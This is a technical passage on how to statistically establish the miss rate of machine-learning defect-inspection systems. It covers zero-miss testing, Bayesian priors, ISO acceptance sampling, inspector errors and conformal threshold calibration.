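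Salako and Zhao use a model in which each result can depend on the one before. Its two parameters are the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure follows a failure. If a system misses 1% of defects overall, but misses the next defect half the time after a miss, their formula gives it a 22% chance of passing the 299-defect test, compared with 5% if results were independent. The test would need 591 defects to restore 95% confidence. In the extreme case, where the first result repeats for the whole test, the system passes 99% of the time no matter how many defects the team adds.

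The result applies only to the system tested, including its camera, lighting, software and reject threshold. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose a certification process for aircraft software. They exclude models that keep learning after approval, since the model in use would then be unverified. They also want a quality or certification team to hold the final test set, so that developers never see it.

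### Testing again until the system passes

Developers should not see the test set because each extra attempt weakens the result. Suppose a system misses 1% of defects and must catch all 299 defects in a test to pass. It has a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, the team adjusts the model in a way that makes no real difference, collects 299 new defects and tries again. The chance that the system has passed at least once is 22% after five attempts, 40% after ten and more than 50% after fourteen. If the team reports only the successful attempt, it will claim 95% confidence for a procedure that approves this system far more than 5% of the time.

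Reusing the same 299 defects to test a retrained model can make its miss rate look lower than it is. A system with a 3% miss rate would miss about nine of them. If the team adds those nine images to the training data, the new model will probably catch all 299, partly because it has already seen the difficult ones. Its miss rate on new defects could still be close to 3%.

Extending a failed test causes a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose the team gets one miss in 299 defects, then adds 174 more to reach the 473 in the table. A system that misses 1% of defects can now pass with no misses in the first 299, or with one miss there and none in the added 174, so its total chance of passing is 7.6%.

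A factory can allow for several attempts if it decides on the number in advance. To keep the total risk of a wrong pass below 5% over ten attempts, it must limit the risk to 0.5% per attempt, which means the system has to catch 528 defects without a miss. Each attempt after a change to the system needs 528 new defects.

When a program fails a test, safety engineers commonly fix the fault and restart the count at zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it handle 4,602 random cases without failing can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. If the program fails once and the failure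 stays on the record, the same confidence requires 9,229 cases in total. A team that restarted its count after a failure on case 1,000 would stop at 5,602.

A retrained inspection model may need even more caution, because retraining can change all of its parameters and the model may then miss defects it used to catch.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993 two pairs of researchers separately argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates then required of the most critical software. One pair, Butler and Finelli, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* while working at NASA, where the typical requirement was a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million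 years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Using data from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli projected how one program's failure rate would fall as its developers removed bugs. The program would reach the target rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The later a bug turns up, the less often it causes a failure, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less.

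Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system, and the system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only 50%. By the same reasoning, an inspection system that has caught 299 defects in a row has about an even chance of catching all of the next 299.

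Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test, because testers can then run decades' worth of inputs in a short time. If a system receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the one-in-a-billion requirement. An inspection system seems to fit this exception, since it rarely encounters defects and can score stored images quickly. To bound its miss rate at one in a million, it would have to catch about 3 million defects, which a computer could score in three and a half days at a tenth of a second each.

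But the test needs 3 million independent defects, which the illustrative factory would take 30,000 years to produce. Butler and Finelli added that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than running the program. For inspection, this means confirming by another method, such as cutting the part open, that the defect is really there.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and reference answers could be trusted. Human inspectors' labels can also be wrong. If the inspectors overlooked 2% of all defects and the system misses the same ones, a miss rate of 0.1% measured against their labels means a true miss rate of about 2.1%, however long the test runs.

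They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The bound a test can establish depends on how much evidence the testers can collect about the particular system. For the illustrative factory, a zero-miss test on natural defects can probably reach a bound of 1%, but reaching 0.1% would require the factory to make realistic defects or collect them from elsewhere.

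The rarity of defects makes this less serious, though. If 1 part in 100,000 is defective, an escape rate of one per billion parts requires a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. To show that, the system would have to catch 29,956 defects without a miss. Collecting that many would still take 300 years, and the factory would also have to be sure that defects stay that rare.

### Starting from prior evidence

If testing can't provide enough evidence, an assessor can use Bayesian inference to add knowledge from other sources. The assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and then uses the test results to update it to a posterior. Confidence then has a different meaning. A Bayesian who is 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% believes there is a 95% probability that it is.

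Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 80% sure that the miss rate is below 0.1%", but not a probability for every value between 0 and 1. When a test has few or no misses, the answer depends heavily on these invented details. In **conservative Bayesian inference**, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that gives the least favourable answer while agreeing with those statements.

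Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars. The assessor is confident to a degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. When no failures occur, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n successes, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

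θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this formula to an inspection system with a goal of 0.1% and a limit of 1%.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Defects to catch, without a miss, for 95% confidence that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 83 defects, compared with 299 in the ordinary test. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an assessor with 95% prior confidence needs no test because they have already assumed the conclusion.

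So it matters where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, verification of the simpler parts of the system, and the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows that if n earlier products all met their target, and the assessor starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier whose last eight systems met the 0.1% goal could therefore justify 90%. But showing that each of the eight had a miss rate below 0.1% would have taken about 3,000 known defects per system, or years of reliable reports from customers. The new system would also have to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. For most inspection systems today, the 90% is likely to be based on opinion.

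The savings can also disappear after one miss. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence also states that no real system has a miss rate below one in a million. If the system then misses one defect, the number of defects needed rises from 83 to 992, about twice the 473 in the ordinary test. Under the least favourable prior, a good system is nearly perfect and would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence that the system is bad. If the assessor can't rule out a miss rate of zero, no number of later catches is enough.

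Recent work has mostly examined what happens when the assumptions are doubtful. In an example from Salako and Zhao, the assessor doubts that the trials are independent and gives a 5% probability to failures that cluster together. As successes accumulate, confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. A good system would produce a very long run without a failure, but so would a bad system whose results were strongly correlated, for example because the test cases were all easy. An assessor who suspects this should look for more varied defects before collecting more of the same kind.

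The type of each error matters, as well as the number of errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, and so can make false alarms or misses. They compare an assessor who knows only that an error occurred with one who also knows its type. After one error, the first assessor can calculate that a modest amount of further testing will restore confidence, when a cautious calculation that includes the error types requires about a thousand times more. Depending on the prior evidence, confidence may never recover. Their method bounds the rate of all errors together, so a factory would have to adapt it to bound the miss rate, but a factory also loses information it needs if it logs only "wrong decisions" without recording which were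 misses.

Evidence from before a change can keep some of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's 90% confidence limits how much it can contribute. The calculation assumes the car itself stays the same, so a factory could use it when the parts change, but would need further work to use it after retraining the model.

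Assessors can also build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which at first needs enough evidence for only six months of operation with a small fleet. Safe operation in that period then helps justify the next period, with more aircraft. A factory could start a new system on one line, keep the existing inspection after it, and add every defect that either finds to the count of known defects. The count would still omit defects that both miss.

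## Acceptance sampling: checking the product after inspection

Known defects are scarce, but a factory with an inspection system has millions of parts that passed. Its engineers could use **acceptance sampling**, which means thoroughly examining a random sample from a batch of these parts to decide whether to accept the whole batch.

The theory of acceptance sampling began at Bell Laboratories, where Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect a buyer from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. During the Second World War the US Army and Navy developed their own schemes, which they merged in 1950 into the military standard MIL-STD-105. According to Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 1974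 with minor changes, and its core tables have stayed the same since. The current version is the third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), published in January 2026.

### A plan and its curve

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, n and c. An inspector draws n parts at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the batch if there are c or fewer. For a batch of 1,200 parts and a quality limit of 1%, ISO 2859-1 sets n at 80 and c at 2.

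If a share p of the parts in the batch is defective, and the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch, the chance that the plan accepts it is

Pa = Σ (i = 0 to c) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the same sum, with misses in place of defective parts. The graph of Pa against p is the plan's **operating characteristic curve**. For the plan with n = 80 and c = 2, some points on it are:

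| Share of the batch that is defective | Chance that the plan accepts the batch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 6.5% | 10% |
| 8% | 4% |

An ideal curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the limit, but that requires inspecting the whole batch. Any smaller sample leaves two risks. The **producer's risk** is the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality, and the **consumer's risk** is the chance of accepting a batch of some stated bad quality. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as the customary values. In this plan the producer's risk is 5% for a batch that is 1% defective, and the consumer's risk is 10% for a batch that is 6.5% defective, or 78 bad parts out of 1,200.

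When a supplier samples to a 1% limit, a batch that is 3% defective passes more than half the time, so a customer cannot assume that accepted batches are at most 1% defective.

### What the quality limit refers to

The 1% figure is the **acceptance quality limit** (AQL), formerly the "acceptable quality level". The final draft of ISO's standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025) defines it as the "worst tolerable quality level" and applies it only to schemes with switching rules. Under these rules, the customer moves to tightened inspection when quality deteriorates, and stops accepting batches on the basis of samples if quality does not recover. A supplier whose process is worse than the limit will eventually have so many batches rejected that it has to improve. ISO describes this as "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier.

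The limit therefore applies to the average quality of one production process over a long series of batches, not to any single batch. A factory that changes its process often may never produce a long enough series. ISO has a separate standard for isolated batches, ISO 2859-2, which indexes its sampling plans by a quality level so poor that the plans will rarely accept a batch at that level (ISO, 2020).

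Customers still have to decide about each batch. Göb and colleagues calculated the probability that an accepted batch is worse than the AQL, given what the inspector found in the sample. For many plans, they found that this was almost certain when the batch only just passes and the assessor has no prior knowledge of the process. In the example plan, an inspector who finds two defective parts in 80, or 2.5%, must accept the batch. Without prior knowledge, the probability that the process has a defect rate above 1% is then 95%. A good production record lowers that probability, so much of the assurance that people attribute to the sample comes from the record.

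ISO 2859-1 also gives tables for the long-run average share of defective parts that reaches the customer, assuming that the factory checks every part in each rejected batch and replaces the bad ones. This average is roughly the incoming defective share multiplied by Pa, and for the example plan it never exceeds about 1.7%, however bad production gets. When production is very good, the plan accepts nearly every batch, so sampling barely improves the quality of what the customer receives.

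The 2026 edition adds skip-lot sampling. After ten consecutive good batches, a qualified producer may have only two in five batches inspected, chosen at random. This is a sensible reward when defects are common, but in the illustrative factory, where 1 part in 100,000 is defective, ten samples of 80 would all be clean 99% of the time even if the inspection system had been switched off.

### Zero-acceptance plans for critical defects

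Plans for critical defects set the acceptance number, c, at zero, so a single defective part in the sample is enough to reject the batch. An acceptance number of two is reasonable for scratched paint, but if the defect can kill, it would require an inspector who has found two dangerous parts to release the batch they came from.

Zero-acceptance plans also need smaller samples for the same consumer's risk. A zero-acceptance plan needs 35 parts instead of 80 to keep the chance of accepting a batch that is 6.5% defective at 10%. But it rejects 30% of batches that are 1% defective, while the larger plan rejects 5%. Quality Digest makes the same comparison with the plans in ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the American standard derived from MIL-STD-105 (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*), and concludes that zero-acceptance plans are viable only for a supplier that is extremely confident in its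 quality.

A batch can contain defects even if the sample has none. If one part in a batch of 1,200 is defective, a sample of 125, which ISO 2859-1 uses for an AQL of 0.1%, would miss it 90% of the time, and a sample of 315, for an AQL of 0.04%, would miss it 74% of the time. At an AQL of 0.01%, the smallest in the standard, the sample is the whole batch. FAO, the UN food agency, warns in its sampling guidelines that no plan can ensure that every item in a batch conforms.

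For critical characteristics, the US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* requires a contractor to either screen every unit automatically or use a fail-safe manufacturing operation, and then verify the screening with the standard's most demanding sampling level. If anyone finds a critical defect at any stage, the contractor must keep defective units from reaching the government, notify the government's representative, find and correct the cause, and screen all available units. A learned inspection system that examines every part is a form of automated screening, so its owner may well expect sampling to show whether it works.

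### Is the batch good, or is the detector good?

Engineers judge a batch by examining parts drawn from it at random, whereas they judge a detector by running defective parts through it and counting the misses. The Bosch test that Krishnaraj and Chopade report is a test of the detector. It can't be used to estimate how many defective needles are in a shipment, because 27% of the needles in the test were defective and the defect rate in production is presumably far lower.

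The opposite confusion, taking a clean sample as evidence that the inspection system works, is more dangerous. Suppose that engineers at the illustrative factory tear down 1,000 passed parts and find no defects. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of passed parts are defective. But with no inspection at all, only 0.001% of parts would be defective, and the same teardown would have found no defects 99 times in 100.

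With inspection and a 2% miss rate, two defective parts escape among 10 million. To show by teardown that the escape rate is no higher than this, the factory can use the zero-miss formula, with passed parts in place of known defects:

(1 − 0.0000002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This gives n of about 15 million parts, all of which must be free of defects. The factory makes 10 million parts a year, and torn-down parts can't be sold.

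The detector test needs only 149 known defects, all caught, to show a miss rate below 2%. The teardown of passed parts needs 100,000 times as many parts, a factor equal to one divided by the prevalence. In general, if neither test finds a miss, it takes about 3/m known defects to show a miss rate below m, and about 3/(πm) passed parts to show the corresponding escape rate is below πm, where π is the prevalence. The teardown needs more because nearly all of its parts were good before inspection, so they provide no evidence about the system's ability to catch bad ones.

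Tearing down 15 million parts bounds the defect rate of the process, which matters for future production. Bounding the number of defects in one year's output takes fewer teardowns, because each part examined leaves one fewer that could be defective. To be 95% confident that the year's 10 million parts contained no more than two defective ones, the factory would have to tear down 6.3 million without finding any, leaving 3.7 million to sell.

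To calculate the escape rate, the factory needs the prevalence of defects as well as the detector test results. It can estimate the prevalence from the number of defects it catches and the miss rate. If its inspection never catches some type of defect, its estimates of both the prevalence and the escape rate will be too low.

### What sampling passed parts can still catch

Random teardown can reveal such a defect because a random sample of finished parts can include anything the line produces, whereas a test with known defects includes only the types somebody has thought to collect. For example, a teardown of finished cells could have revealed the shifted electrodes in Volkswagen's batteries, if enough cells were affected.

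How many is enough depends on the sample. The illustrative factory makes about 27,000 parts a day. Suppose it tears down 300 of them, which destroys about 1% of its output, and one morning a worn tool starts producing a defect the model has never seen and always passes.

| Share of parts with the new defect | Chance of finding one on the first day | Days until the chance of finding one reaches 95% | Defective parts made by then |
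|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1 | about 270 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 10 | about 270 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 100 | about 270 |

The last column is constant because the daily sample is always about 1% of production, and the expected number of defective parts sampled has to reach about three before the sample is likely to contain one. Daily teardown therefore limits a disaster to a few hundred defective parts, whatever the defect rate. If the factory holds each day's parts until the teardown is complete, it can keep most of those 270 from customers, but only when the defect is common enough to appear in the first day's sample.

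The sample also has to be spread over the day. If a machine ruins every part it makes for one hour, a random sample of 300 from the whole day will almost certainly include some of those parts, but a random sample of ten will miss them all about two times in three. If an inspector takes all 300 at the start of the first shift, the sample will include ruined parts only if the fault happens then.

This use of sampling differs from the one the wartime standards were written for. Göb and colleagues criticise those standards for treating sampling as a stand-alone decision to accept or reject, and argue that it should supply information to the rest of the quality system. That use is better for a factory with very rare defects, because its samples will almost never lead it to reject a batch. At the expected escape rate, a factory that tears down 300 parts a day would find a defective one about every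 45 years, so finding even one would be important information.

### Sampling with an imperfect inspector

The calculations so far assume that whoever examines the sample makes no mistakes. Traditional sampling standards make the same assumption, as Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) point out in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 has a clause of less than a page on inspection errors.

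Collins, Case and Bennett worked out the effect of such errors on single sampling plans in 1973. Let a be the share of good parts that the sample's inspector wrongly calls defective, and b the share of defective parts that the inspector misses. If the true defective share is p, the inspector will see an apparent share of

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

This is the formula for the share of parts an inspection system flags, applied to the person or machine that checks the sample. Replacing p with p′ in the formula for Pa gives the plan's real curve. The next table shows the result for the plan with n = 80 and c = 2.

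| True defective share | Accepted, perfect inspector | Accepted, inspector misses 20% | Accepted, inspector misses 20% and wrongly rejects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 97% | 83% |
| 3% | 57% | 70% | 49% |
| 6.5% | 10% | 21% | 12% |

Misses alone double the consumer's risk at 6.5%. Adding false rejects reverses most of that increase, but only because the plan then rejects more batches of every quality, including 5% of perfect ones. This inspector accepts more of the worst batches and fewer of the good ones than a perfect inspector would, which is what Maisano and colleagues mean by errors flattening the curve.

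Zero-acceptance plans are especially sensitive to false rejects, since one is enough to reject the batch. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found that the chance of acceptance falls drastically even when both error rates are 1%. With a sample of 299 and a 1% false-reject rate, a zero-acceptance plan would reject 95% of defect-free batches. Chattinnawat also found that the usual shortcut of putting p′ into the binomial formula overstates the chance of acceptance compared with an exact calculation, especially when defects are very rare.

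Aerospace and defence companies sometimes have several inspectors examine the same sample without seeing each other's results. Maisano and colleagues derived curves for these plans and found that a majority vote works well even with moderate to high error rates. They also studied calling a part good only if every inspector agrees, which makes the plan far too severe unless errors are very rare. For example, if three inspectors make independent errors, each missing 20% of defective parts and wrongly rejecting 1% of good ones, a majority vote misses 10% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 0.03% of good ones. If all three must agree that a part is good, they miss only 0.8% of defective parts but wrongly reject 3% of good ones, and the example plan then rejects 43% of perfect batches. Requiring agreement may still be justified where a defect can kill, provided that the factory re-examines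 the flagged parts instead of scrapping the batch.

If the illustrative factory's teardown laboratory wrongly calls 1 good part in 10,000 defective, its false findings will outnumber real escapes by about 500 to 1. The laboratory will therefore have to confirm each finding, which gives it another chance to explain away a real defect, as the inspectors of the Pratt & Whitney fan blades did.

If the laboratory overlooks a share b of the escapes it examines, the required number of teardowns that find no defect rises from 15 million to 15 million divided by (1 − b), so a laboratory that misses 20% needs almost 19 million. b is also likely to be higher than the laboratory's ordinary miss rate, because the only defective parts in its sample are those the inspection system has already missed, which are probably harder to see. A second inspector who works from the same camera images might find 80%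 of ordinary defects but only 20% of the ones the model passed, which would raise the requirement to 75 million. Running the sample through the same model again will find almost none of the escapes in it.

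## Setting the reject threshold with a statistical guarantee

The calculations for known defects assumed that engineers had fixed the reject threshold before the test. Often, though, they choose it using those same defects, lowering it until the system flags every one and then reporting 100% recall.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* uses good fabric alone to calculate a threshold that should flag about 1% of good frames. It then replaces that threshold with one 7.7 times lower, chosen on the test images so that the screener would flag all 20 defective frames. At that setting, the screener also flagged half of the good frames. The paper acknowledges that the perfect score is a product of calibration, not an independent estimate of recall.

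Any model, even one that scores parts at random, will catch every known defect if the threshold is low enough, so 100% recall on those defects is no evidence that the model is good. The position of the threshold does, however, support a statement about future defects.

### A threshold just below the lowest score

Suppose the engineers have n known defects that played no part in training the model, and they set the threshold just below the lowest of the n scores. Ignoring ties, the system will miss the next defect only if it scores lower than all of them. Assume that the n + 1 defects are **exchangeable**, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Each is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one does is

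1/(n + 1).

With 50 known defects, the expected miss rate is 1/51, or about 2%.

This is an average over all the sets of 50 defects that the factory might have collected. The factory has only one set, and its lowest score may be unusually high. To bound the miss rate for that one threshold, pick a rate p and find the score below which a share p of all defects fall. The system misses more than p of defects only if all n known defects scored above that point, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

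1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 defects the bound is 5.8%, almost three times the average.

| Known defects, all caught | Expected miss rate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the true miss rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 5% |

A system whose threshold was fixed before the test gets the same upper bound if it catches all n defects, but its result is more informative because it could have missed some. Its true miss rate may also be far below the bound. A threshold set at the lowest of the n defects' scores always catches all n, and its miss rate averages 1/(n + 1) however good the model is. Krishnaraj and Chopade fixed their models and thresholds before running the 380 Bosch needles. They took the size limits in their acceptance rules from existing standards, using a calibration target to convert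 millimetres to pixels. Their system caught 104 of 104 defects in a test it could have failed.

When the reject threshold is set at the lowest score among the known defects, a better model produces fewer false rejects rather than fewer misses. With 50 known defects, a model that scored parts at random would reject about 98% of good parts.

### Guarantees on average

The lowest-score rule is a special case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. These methods use held-out examples to make a guarantee about the next example, without assuming anything about how the model works. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended them to other kinds of error, including the miss rate. For an inspection system, the steps of **conformal risk control** are:

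1. Set aside n known defects that the model has not been trained on, called the calibration set.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable average miss rate.
3. For each possible threshold, count k, the number of calibration defects that the system would miss.
4. Use the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 is added in case the next defect is a miss, the worst case. If α is 2%, a factory with 50 defects can allow no misses among them, and a factory with 99 can allow one. If α is 1%, no threshold works with only 50 defects, so the method falls back to flagging every part.

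The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of gut polyps, setting the method to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels in an image on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, the miss rate was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of that spread is noise from the 781 images used to check each split, but these odds are still too poor for a user who needs to stay below 10%.

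Vovk also calculated how the error rate of a calibrated system varies from one calibration set to another. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports that a target of 10% with 1,000 calibration examples typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%, and that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. The illustrative factory would need ten years to produce 1,000 defects.

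### Guarantees for the system actually deployed

An average guarantee may suit a supplier that calibrates hundreds of systems and cares about their combined miss rate, but a factory that depends on one threshold needs a guarantee for that threshold. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for this. The user chooses an error limit α and a small probability δ, and the method guarantees that the calibrated system's true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

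The engineers calculate an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each possible threshold. They then use the highest threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every lower threshold. Because each defect is either caught or missed, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound, which is also used for testing. To have 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1%, the engineers can set the threshold just below the lowest of 299 defect scores, the second lowest of 473, or the third lowest of 628. The permitted number of misses depends only on n, so the engineers make no choices after seeing the scores.

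Setting the threshold where the measured miss rate equals the target is much less reliable. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that the more serious error occurred in at most 5% of the data. The true rate was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Averaging over five subsets of the data, a common way of checking a model, did no better. They instead choose the threshold by its rank among held-out scores, using the same binomial sum.

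Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 held-out defects, the same number as a zero-miss test, while guaranteeing it on average requires 99. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the general minimum for the confidence guarantee as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the miss-rate limit and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With fewer defects, no threshold chosen from the held-out scores can meet the guarantee.

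A high-confidence guarantee on the miss rate can be converted into a guarantee on the average miss rate. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) relates high-confidence guarantees to tolerance regions, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s. If a method gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the average miss rate is at most 5.95%, since the system might miss every defect in the other 5% of cases. For a threshold at the lowest of 299 scores, the average is only 0.33%, because the miss rate is very unlikely to be far above the limit, with about a 1 in 400 chance of exceeding 2%.

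### What the calibration defects must be like

Both guarantees depend on the calibration defects resembling those the system will encounter. Bates and colleagues point out that the training data can come from elsewhere, so a factory could train on artificial defects as long as it calibrates on defects representative of its production. If production changes afterwards, the guarantees may no longer hold.

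Like a test set, the calibration set is often unrepresentative from the start because it contains only defects that somebody has found. Suppose earlier inspectors always overlooked the faintest 10% of defects, and all of these score below every known defect. With 50 known defects, the expected miss rate is then about 12% instead of 2%.

The engineers also have to calibrate on defective parts alone. A 1% limit on wrong decisions in ordinary production has the same weakness as accuracy, because a system that passes every part will satisfy it.

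Like a test result, the guarantee covers only the average over all types of defect. *A Gentle Introduction* addresses this by calibrating each group separately. An inspection system with a single score could calculate a threshold for each type of defect and use the lowest, since lowering the threshold never adds misses. However, each type needs its own calibration set, so eight types with 299 defects each would require 2,392 defects.

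Finally, the deployed system must calculate scores exactly as it did during calibration. The fabric team calibrated its threshold using 32-bit numbers, then ran the screener with 16-bit numbers so it would fit on a small computer. The team acknowledges that it did not check whether this changed which frames the screener flagged.

### Pixels and parts

A guarantee may cover something other than missed parts. Shen and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, applied conformal risk control to a model that estimates the probability that each pixel in an image of steel belongs to a defect. The method sets the probability threshold for marking a pixel.

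One study used a public set of 1,800 images of hot-rolled steel and controlled the average share of an image's defect pixels that the system leaves unmarked. It repeated the experiment with 30%, 50% and 70% of the data used for calibration. The observed rate was between 8.2% and 9.1% for a target of 10%, and between 27.1% and 28.3% for a target of 30%.

A system can meet the 10% target for missed defect area by marking 90% of every defect, in which case it can flag every defective part, or by marking nine defects out of ten completely and the tenth not at all, in which case it passes one defective part in ten. The share of defective parts that pass also depends on how much marked area it takes to reject a part. If a single marked pixel is enough, at most 10% of defective images pass on average, but one stray pixel will also reject a good part. If the system must mark at least half of the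 defect's area, the same guarantee allows up to 20% of defective images to pass.

A factory can avoid this by calibrating on whole parts. It gives each part one score, for example the size of its largest marked area, and applies the method to those scores. Each part then counts as one calibration example, however many images or pixels it has.

Shen and Liu also controlled the false discovery rate, the share of marked pixels that are not part of a defect. This limits false alarms, not misses. Their argument for the guarantee is also flawed, because conformal risk control requires an error that never increases as the system marks more pixels. They state that the false discovery rate meets this requirement, but marking more pixels usually increases it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the error can increase, it can end up close to its maximum whatever the target.

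In the steel experiments, the observed rates stayed below their targets despite the flaw. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for errors of this kind and applies them to the false discovery rate in tumour images. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is also possible when the calibration set is large enough compared with the number of candidate thresholds. A factory that controls only its miss rate doesn't need either result, because lowering the reject threshold never adds misses.

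### Letting the system abstain

A system can use two thresholds. It passes parts that score below the lower one, rejects those that score above the upper one, and refers the rest for further inspection, which researchers call abstention. If a referral counts as a catch, the system misses a defective part only when the part scores below the lower threshold, so all the calculations above apply to that threshold. The upper threshold determines how many flagged parts the factory scraps without further inspection.

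A defective part can still escape after it is referred. If the system passes 2% of defective parts and refers 30% of them, and the next inspection misses a fifth of those referred, 8% of defective parts escape. Whether a person or another machine does that inspection, its miss rate needs evidence too.

*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) builds abstention into a certificate for image restoration. Some inspection systems sharpen or enlarge an image before a detector examines it, which can hide a faint defect or cause the detector to report one that isn't there. The *SafeRestore* system prepares six versions of each image, including the unrestored one, and uses fitted scores to choose the safest. It then either returns that version automatically or sends the image for review.

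The certificate limits two rates to 15% each, with 90% confidence that both limits hold. The first, which Yang and Wang call evidence loss, is the share of returned defective images in which the detector finds less than a quarter of the defect pixels. The second is the share of all returned images in which the detector marks more than 0.2% of the clean area as defective. They used 4,591 public electron microscope images, which they blurred and degraded in a controlled way. They chose the review threshold on about 30% of the calibration images, then tested it once on the rest with exact binomial bounds.

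Yang and Wang trained the system five times, and it passed once. In that run, 14 of 158 returned defective images had evidence loss, which gives an upper bound of 13.5%. Another run had 20 of 169, and its bound of 16.7% was over the limit. Always enlarging images with bicubic interpolation, an ordinary method, passed three times out of five. Yang and Wang warn against deploying whichever run passes, because the chance of a false certificate is at most 10% for one system but can be as high as 50% when choosing among five separately certified systems.

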